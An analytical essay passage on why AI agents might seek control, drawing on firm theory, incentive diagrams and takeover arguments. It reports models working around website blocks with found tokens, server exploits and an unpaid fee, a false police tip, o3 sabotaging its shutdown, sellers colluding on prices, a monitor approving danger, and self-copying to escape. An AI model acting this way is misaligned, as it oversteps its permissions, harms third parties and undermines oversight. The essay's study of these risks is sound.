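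*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) studied LLM agents acting as sellers in a simulated market where buyers and sellers post offers continuously. The sellers colluded more when they could message each other, and some models colluded more than others. Pressure from people in authority, including oversight and demands for urgent results, also changed the sellers' behavior. The experiment varied communication and who applied the pressure, but not how much the sellers already knew about each other's plans.

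One way to test why sellers raise prices would be to show each seller its rival's next price before it chooses its own. If sellers raise prices mainly to avoid guessing, seeing that price should make collusion less common. If they do it for profit, they may collude more, because each can immediately spot and respond to a rival's price cut. The two motives lead to opposite predictions, so this is a better test than looking at prices alone.

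### How good are models at forecasting?

The better an agent can forecast with little effort, the less it needs control merely to avoid surprises. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, measures forecasting accuracy with questions about events that haven't happened yet, so a model can't have read the answers. It uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gives and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

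In October 2025 the institute reported a difficulty-adjusted score of 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model in its comparison, and 0.081 for superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction. These are roughly the scores someone would get if their forecasts were always off by 32 and 28 percentage points, respectively. By extending the trend in the models' results, the institute expected them to match superforecasters around November 2026, with a range of December 2025 to January 2028. The leading models of late 2026 are several generations newer than GPT-4.5, so the 2025 scores probably understate how well they forecast.

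Forecasting also takes little time or computing power for an agent, which can read hundreds of documents about a supplier in minutes. To gain control over the supplier, however, the agent has to pay, persuade or deceive it. Other things being equal, AI agents should therefore respond to uncertainty with forecasts more often than human managers do.

But an agent's skill at forecasting elections or share prices is a poor guide to how well it can predict a particular wholesaler. A new supplier may lack the long record that public events leave, and a dishonest one will try to mislead anyone who investigates it. Opus 4.8's losses to fraudulent wholesalers came from this sort of misjudgement. A rival is even harder to predict, because its actions depend on what it expects the agent to do.

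Better forecasting can also help attempts at control succeed. An agent that predicts people and other agents well can tell which rival will accept a price agreement, which supplier will believe a made-up bid and when it is likely to get caught. Better forecasts give an agent less reason to seek control if its only goal is to avoid surprises, but they may make control easier to get if its goal is lower costs or higher prices.

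### Blocked tasks on real websites

An agent may also change its surroundings because something blocks its task, even if it knows exactly what will happen. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases of this kind on real websites. Anthropic attributes most of them to what it calls persistence, meaning that a model that can't complete its task "works around a restriction instead of stopping" (quoted in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026).

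The table combines Anthropic's categories with details from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), a news report.

| What the model wanted | What stood in the way | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| A scientific tool hosted by a university | It couldn't reach the tool | Found a flaw in the university's server and ran commands on it |
| Data behind a local government's property map | An access token | Found working tokens in a settings file and used them |
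| Data from a state agency | A fee | Took a token from a public dashboard and didn't pay |
| Web pages | Limits in its own browsing tool | Used link-shortening services to get around the limits |
| An example task on a random web page | Nothing | Sent an invented murder tip to the police |

The fee shows the difference between the two triggers most clearly. When a model meets a fee, the consequence of not paying is already known. A better forecast wouldn't help, so the model's remaining options are to pay, ask someone, give up or get around the fee. In terms of resource dependence, the model needed something another party controlled, but that party's behaviour wasn't uncertain. Going around the fee was a form of control, because it took the decision about access away from the agency, but it wasn't a response to uncertainty.

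The police tip fits neither trigger. Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages, one of which had a form for tips about an unsolved murder. Its instructions ruled out logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but not sending forms. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal. The gap in its instructions explains this case better than a wish for control does.

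Reward plausibly explains much of the rest. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that cybersecurity evaluations create selection pressure towards persistence and working around obstacles. A model that earns a reward only for finishing will learn to keep trying, and it may treat a fee as another obstacle to work around. The model could have learned the methods by imitation, since people have published many accounts of exploiting badly protected servers, but imitation explains less well why it used them when nobody had asked it to.

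Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how common this behaviour is. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that the company didn't say how many incidents it found or how many transcripts it reviewed. Anthropic also went looking for misconduct, starting with the most serious kind, so its examples can't be used to tell whether models work around restrictions more often when their surroundings are unpredictable.

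An experiment could test whether agents look for workarounds because their tasks are blocked or because they face uncertainty. Researchers could give an agent the same task with a database that always returns the requested record, one that always denies access, and one that returns the record half the time at random. The agent should get only one try at each record, since otherwise it could overcome a random denial by trying again. If blocked tasks are the cause, the agent should look for a workaround most often when the database always denies access, even though that outcome is predictable. If uncertainty is the cause, it should do so at least as often with the random database.

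One existing test did change how uncertain a model was about whether its target was real. In September 2026 Anthropic examined more serious incidents, in which models had attacked real systems during cybersecurity exercises. Its researchers edited one transcript to give the model stronger signs that its situation was real. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but went on attacking. The test didn't vary how predictable the target's defences were, which is the uncertainty that would matter for whether a model seeks control.

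The models in those incidents never moved beyond the exercises they were given, and none tried to coordinate with other agents. Some tried to stop the task. This is a much narrower kind of control than Fable 5's plan to make a competitor dependent on its supplies. The difference may come from the length of the job. An agent that has to earn money for a year can profit from a dependent rival every day, while one that needs a single answer has little use for power over the server after getting it.

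## Which reasons that move firms would also move an AI agent?

Most of a firm's reasons for seeking control would apply to an AI agent only if the agent had goals beyond its current task. An agent can also seek control simply because the firm it works for wants it to.

Suppose the manufacturer hands its purchasing to an AI agent, which finds suppliers, negotiates prices and places orders. The agent runs on a developer's model in someone else's data centre, and the manufacturer gives it passwords and a spending limit.

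### From the firm's reasons to the agent's

An AI agent can forecast quickly and with little effort, so limited foresight gives it less reason to seek control than it gives a manager. It still gives the agent some reason, because suppliers and rivals may have agents that revise their plans just as fast.

Cheaper planning also makes steadiness less valuable. In the earlier example, a manufacturer earned 7 with a fixed input cost but 6 with a perfect forecast, because relying on the forecast meant spending 3 a unit to be ready for either cost. If an agent cuts that spending to 1, the manufacturer earns 8 with the forecast and still 7 with the fixed cost, so the forecast becomes the better choice. But much of the cost of changing a plan comes from carrying out the change. Even if an agent can rewrite a production schedule in seconds, workers will still need days to retool the line.

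A firm that goes bankrupt loses all its later profits. The nearest equivalent for an agent is shutdown or replacement, and how much it loses depends on its goal. Suppose the agent expects to earn the manufacturer 100 over the next few years and a replacement would earn 95. If the agent's goal is for the manufacturer to profit, it loses 5 when the replacement takes over. If its goal is to earn that profit through its own work, it loses 100, and if its goal is only to complete today's order, it loses nothing.

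Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, call a goal "indexical" if it counts only when the agent itself achieves it. They cite tests by Palisade Research in which o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more when also told in their instructions that this was their only copy and that they would never run again. Some models seem to treat the loss of a last copy as worse, though they could be imitating stories about machines that fear death.

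In hold-up, what an agent has learned about one operator, such as which suppliers deliver late and which rules have exceptions, corresponds to a firm's specialized tooling. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that moving such context across boundaries is often the costly transaction among AI agents. But the manufacturer bears the risk, because it has paid for that context. If the agent's notes work only with one developer's model, the developer can raise its price. The agent would have a stake of its own only if it needed the context for a goal that outlasts the job.

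Managers may want control because it brings them pay, status or job security. An AI has no salary to protect, but training can leave it with goals its developer didn't intend, and its operator then faces the same problem as shareholders with an unreliable manager. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. It had come to value a means for its own sake, much as a manager might value the size of the company.

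Thorstad doubts that language models would go wrong so badly, because they can explain why hoarding keys is a mistake. GPT-4o, an older model, refused on moral grounds when asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. But a model's answer to a question is weak evidence of what it will do on a long job. Claude Fable 5, for example, called price fixing unethical in Andon Labs' simulation and then proposed it.

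Control-seeking could also spread without anyone intending it, if firms that fail to secure their supplies close and the rest survive. Arbel and colleagues expect a similar process among companies run by AIs, in which those that squander their money and computing power "die". Their argument is about internal management, though, and a company can look after its resources without controlling anyone else. At present, developers and customers do most of the selecting. They keep models that finish their tasks, which may favour models that work around obstacles, and they discard models they catch gaining unauthorised access. A model that gains such access to finish its tasks could therefore be kept if nobody notices.

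A firm can gain control lawfully by buying a supplier's shares, signing a long-term contract or hiring a lobbyist, whereas an AI agent generally can't own anything or sign a contract in its own name. In *From Slaves to Synths?*, Chesterman (2026) notes that legal systems have granted legal personality to corporations and other non-human entities for practical reasons, such as accountability, or because of their moral worth and autonomy, but concludes that neither kind of reason yet justifies doing so for AI.

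Arbel and colleagues propose an "algorithmic corporation" that people would own and AIs would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. An AI manager could lawfully buy a supplier, but a court could also take some of the company's resources as damages. Without such a company, an agent can gain control only by persuading its operator to acquire it or by breaking the rules.

### An agent's dependence on its developer

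The purchasing agent itself depends on others for computing power, access to the manufacturer's systems and permission to spend money. Arbel and colleagues count permissions as resources too, and point out that an AI needs computing power to run and can use more of it to reason for longer and start more copies. By Pfeffer and Salancik's tests, this is an extreme case of dependence, because the resources are critical, other parties decide who gets them, and the agent has few substitutes.

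In Emerson's definition, dependence also rises with how much a party cares about the goals at stake. An agent that wants nothing after today's order doesn't depend on tomorrow's computing power, so a threat to withhold it has no effect. Arbel and colleagues want the law to govern AIs partly through such threats. These would work only on agents with lasting goals, which also have the most reason to escape the threats. A developer can also retrain an agent to change what it wants, a power no supplier has over a firm.

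If the agent did have lasting goals, it could try each of Emerson's four ways to rebalance the relationship. The mildest is to need less. The agent could use a smaller model for routine orders, which would also save the manufacturer money, or drop part of its task.

An agent could also look for other sources of computing power. Using a second data centre that the manufacturer has approved is an ordinary precaution, but a copy on a server that nobody has approved takes the agent out of its operator's control. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), imagine a superintelligence that compresses its code, hides copies where nobody would look and eventually builds its own supply chains. Arbel and colleagues doubt that copying a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, would always count as an escape. The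 agent may also consist of memories and context that stay behind, and if its goals are indexical, meaning that they refer to the agent itself, the copy's success may not matter to it.

Emerson's third operation, giving status, would make the manufacturer need the agent more. The agent could do this by flattering the purchasing manager or by doing excellent work. The operation is hard to police because good service and deliberate entrenchment may look the same for years. The manufacturer can, however, check whether the agent keeps records clear enough for a replacement to take over.

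The last operation is a coalition, in which several agents act together so that the manufacturer can't replace one with another. Carlsmith, in the second essay of the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, describes an AI that is meant to monitor another but approves behaviour it recognizes as dangerous. Copies of the same model are the most likely to share goals, although each copy might seek power only for itself. Models that different companies train by different methods are less likely to go wrong together. The manufacturer could therefore have another developer's model check the agent's orders, for much the same reason it keeps a second supplier. A coalition could also backfire if the manufacturer noticed it. Rogan and Greve found that clients withdrew when their advertising agencies merged, and the manufacturer could likewise give some of the purchasing back to people.

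Emerson's "cost reduction" makes obedience less painful without changing the imbalance of power. It includes changes in values, as when children adopt their parents' rules. Training an AI to accept oversight is similar, except that the stronger party causes the change.

Casciaro and Piskorski found that firms are more likely to merge when they depend on each other, and less likely to when one has more power than the other. If the same is true of AI agents, a developer that could easily replace an agent would refuse to let it control the computing power it runs on. A manufacturer that could no longer buy parts without its agent might give it a bigger budget and more permanent access. An agent that wanted more control would then gain most by first making itself indispensable.

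This inference from firms to AI agents has not been tested, and it covers only the kinds of control that the stronger party can refuse. A merger needs the seller's consent, but an agent that finds a working password in a settings file can use it without asking anyone.

### Which variables does a task reward an agent for controlling?

Everitt and colleagues analyse an agent's incentives by drawing arrows from causes to effects. Suppose the purchasing agent's score is the number of parts that arrive on time, and that both its order and the weather affect delivery:

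order → delivery → score

storm → delivery → score

Everitt and colleagues proved that an agent can have an incentive to control a variable only if the diagram has a path of arrows from the agent's decision, through that variable, to the agent's score. Delivery is on such a path, so the agent may have a reason to influence it, for example by paying for a faster lorry. The storm affects the score, but no arrow leads from the order to the storm, so the agent can't influence it, though it can benefit from a weather forecast.

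*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) limits the phrase "incentive to control" to variables the agent can influence, because an incentive ought to predict behaviour. An agent whose goal depends on the weather but that cannot influence it therefore has no incentive to control it in this sense, though it would still value that control if someone could offer it.

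Even observing a variable is sometimes useless. If storms delay parts only by closing the port, and the agent already knows whether the port will be open, a storm forecast adds nothing. In general, observing a variable can help only if the agent learns something about its score that it couldn't learn from its other observations.

The choice of score can create an incentive that the manufacturer doesn't want. If the agent's score is the purchasing manager's rating, the agent can raise it by improving the manager's opinion, either through good service or through misleading reports. The computer scientist Stuart Russell worries that an advanced AI would manipulate its overseer, which Everitt and colleagues interpret as an incentive of this kind.

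They also define a "response incentive", which exists when every best policy depends on some variable. They mention that designers may want an AI to have one for its shutdown button. But an agent can have a reason to obey the button and also a reason to stop people from pressing it. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 10 for finishing the task, 0 for stopping on request, and −40 for carrying on after someone presses the button. Once someone has pressed it, the agent does best to stop. Before then, it can gain up to 10 by preventing the press. If stopping on request also earned 10, that gain would disappear.

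A bounded task similarly removes paths from the diagram. When the agent's score depends only on today's order, there is no path from its decision through next year's computing power to that score.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't compare the strength of different incentives, and that it requires knowing what causes what. An agent may also have learned to pursue something other than its score, as the key collector did. A diagram based on the score would then predict its behaviour poorly.

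### What would an agent give up for control?

An agent may have some incentive to seek control and still have better reasons not to. Carlsmith's earlier work emphasized how useful power is for most objectives, but he now considers some of it too vague about when other reasons outweigh that incentive. In his newer account, an AI that seeks power against its developers' wishes must make plans, consider seeking power, and carry out its plans. It must also care about results far enough ahead to use the power it gains. An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task may not have time to break into more computers and benefit from them.

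Even then, the attempt has to look better to the AI than its best legitimate option. Carlsmith compares how satisfied it would be with that option, how much it wants the power, how much it dislikes the steps needed to get it, and how much it dislikes failing. Suppose honest work is worth 50 to the purchasing agent. Secret control of the supplier's computers is worth 100, minus 20 for the deception involved, and a failed attempt is worth −60. If the chance of success is p, the agent gains by trying when

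80p − 60(1 − p) > 50

so p has to be above about 79%. If the agent disliked the deception enough to subtract 60 instead of 20, it would stay honest even if success were certain, because 40 is less than 50.

Developers can therefore work on an AI's options as well as its motives. Carlsmith compares this to crime, which societies prevent both by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong. These protections weaken if an AI can take over easily and in many ways, because it no longer has to fear failure and can pick a route that its scruples don't rule out. Carlsmith thinks the classic argument for expecting an AI takeover depends on an AI in this position, and finds it disturbingly plausible, but far from obvious, that one could arise if capabilities increase very fast.

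Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI with almost any ambitious goal to seek control. They compare this to refuelling, which nearly all drivers have to do wherever they are going. They think a superintelligence would prefer plans that are more likely to work, and therefore, where possible, plans that leave few or no decisions to others. They also think it would want to stop people from building a rival.

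But leaving others out of a plan makes it more likely to work only if the planner can do their work as well as they can, and firms often can't. Manufacturers buy from independent specialists because the specialists usually know their work better. The argument is most convincing for an AI that could easily do everything itself, which is the kind Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind. It also depends on the AI having goals that more resources would always help it achieve. An agent that only has to deliver 1,000 parts by Friday has little use for a second supplier's factory. If we know nothing about an agent's goals, Gallow's model implies only a modest bias towards predictable actions.

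Seeking power may also require delegation. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) models an AI that wants to make paperclips and can gain power only by switching on a second AI that specializes in gathering it. The second AI would be stronger and have a different goal, so it would keep whatever it took, and the first AI does better to leave it off. General Motors had a milder version of this problem when it bought Fisher Body and still needed the Fisher brothers to run it. Gans's conclusion assumes that the first AI can't strengthen itself directly or build a helper that shares its goal.

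Others put more trust in bounded tasks and training. Carlsmith thinks AIs that plan only a short way ahead can probably do a great deal of useful work. Thorstad argues that even an AI with imperfect moral training could reliably conclude that its own shutdown was better than disempowering humanity. As Tarsney sets it out, the argument that power-seeking AI could be catastrophic assumes instead that nobody can be very sure, before releasing an AI, that training has removed a default tendency. Tarsney thinks it is still unclear whether such tendencies will be hard to remove reliably.

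Bounded tasks look like the safer of these two methods, since they give the agent less reason to seek control and don't rely on its scruples. They don't remove every reason, because an agent can't finish even a short task if someone shuts it down halfway. They also restrict customers more. A manufacturer that wants an AI to help it grow over the next five years needs the agent to pursue a long-term goal, which makes control useful to the agent.

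### When the firm wants control

An AI agent may seek control because its employer has asked it to. If the manufacturer's managers want to buy the supplier, the agent can look up the owners, estimate a price and negotiate. It is acting on the firm's reasons, so it doesn't need lasting goals or a fear of shutdown. Those reasons can include the managers' private wish for a bigger company. This was partly true of the agents in Andon Labs' vending competition, which had instructions to earn more than their rivals.

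Developers can't solve this by training AIs to avoid control altogether. Carlsmith notes that an AI running a company can't be averse to all power-seeking, only to the kinds people didn't intend. It has to know, for example, that it may negotiate a long contract with a supplier but may not fix prices with a rival. Even perfect obedience wouldn't prevent price fixing if the company's managers wanted a cartel.

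AI agents could also change which kind of control firms choose. If agents make contracts cheaper to write and check, transaction-cost economics predicts that firms will own fewer of their suppliers. But agents could make large companies cheaper to manage, which would encourage firms to own more suppliers. Neither change would matter much to a manager who wants to buy a supplier just to run a bigger firm.

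### How far corporations resemble AI agents

Some writers treat the corporation as an artificial agent that already exists. It has goals, makes plans and uses its resources to carry them out, and the law treats it as a single party even though its members change. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* accepts the comparison in a limited sense. Of Bostrom's types of superintelligence, corporations come closest to the collective type, in which many minds achieve more together than any one could. A large company can design an airliner, which no single engineer could do, but it probably can't play Go much better than its best player.

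Companies and AI agents differ most in what restrains them. A company consists of people who have scruples and can go to prison, so an executive may refuse to break the law even if the company would profit. An AI agent has no such members, so any restraint has to come from its training or its surroundings. A company also faces opposition from governments and other companies, whose people think about as fast as its own. An AI that thought much faster and could copy itself might not face comparable opposition. In other respects an AI is easier to control than a company, because its developer can test it in thousands of invented situations and retrain it.

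Organization theorists have also compared groups of AI agents with firms to make the agents work well together. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) compares for-profit organizations with systems of language-model agents and calls for a theory of organization adapted to machines. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* likewise finds organization theory relevant but warns against transferring human teams, hierarchies, committees or markets directly to AI agents, partly because human organizations do more than process information.

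Applying resource dependence theory to AI agents also requires deciding how to count the parties. Emerson's equations describe what one party needs from another, so they require two parties with reasonably stable goals. Arbel and colleagues point out that AIs can copy themselves, split and merge, and that a single conversation may run on chips in several data centres. If the purchasing agent starts seventeen copies of itself to compare suppliers, and they all pursue the same goal, it makes sense to treat them as one party rather than a coalition. If each copy seeks power for itself, the copies depend on one another and may bargain, much as firms do.

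A firm's legal boundary is on record, though its influence may extend further. Arbel and colleagues expect algorithmic corporations to give AIs a similar boundary, because the AIs in charge of a company's money would have reason to share control only with AIs that had the same goals.
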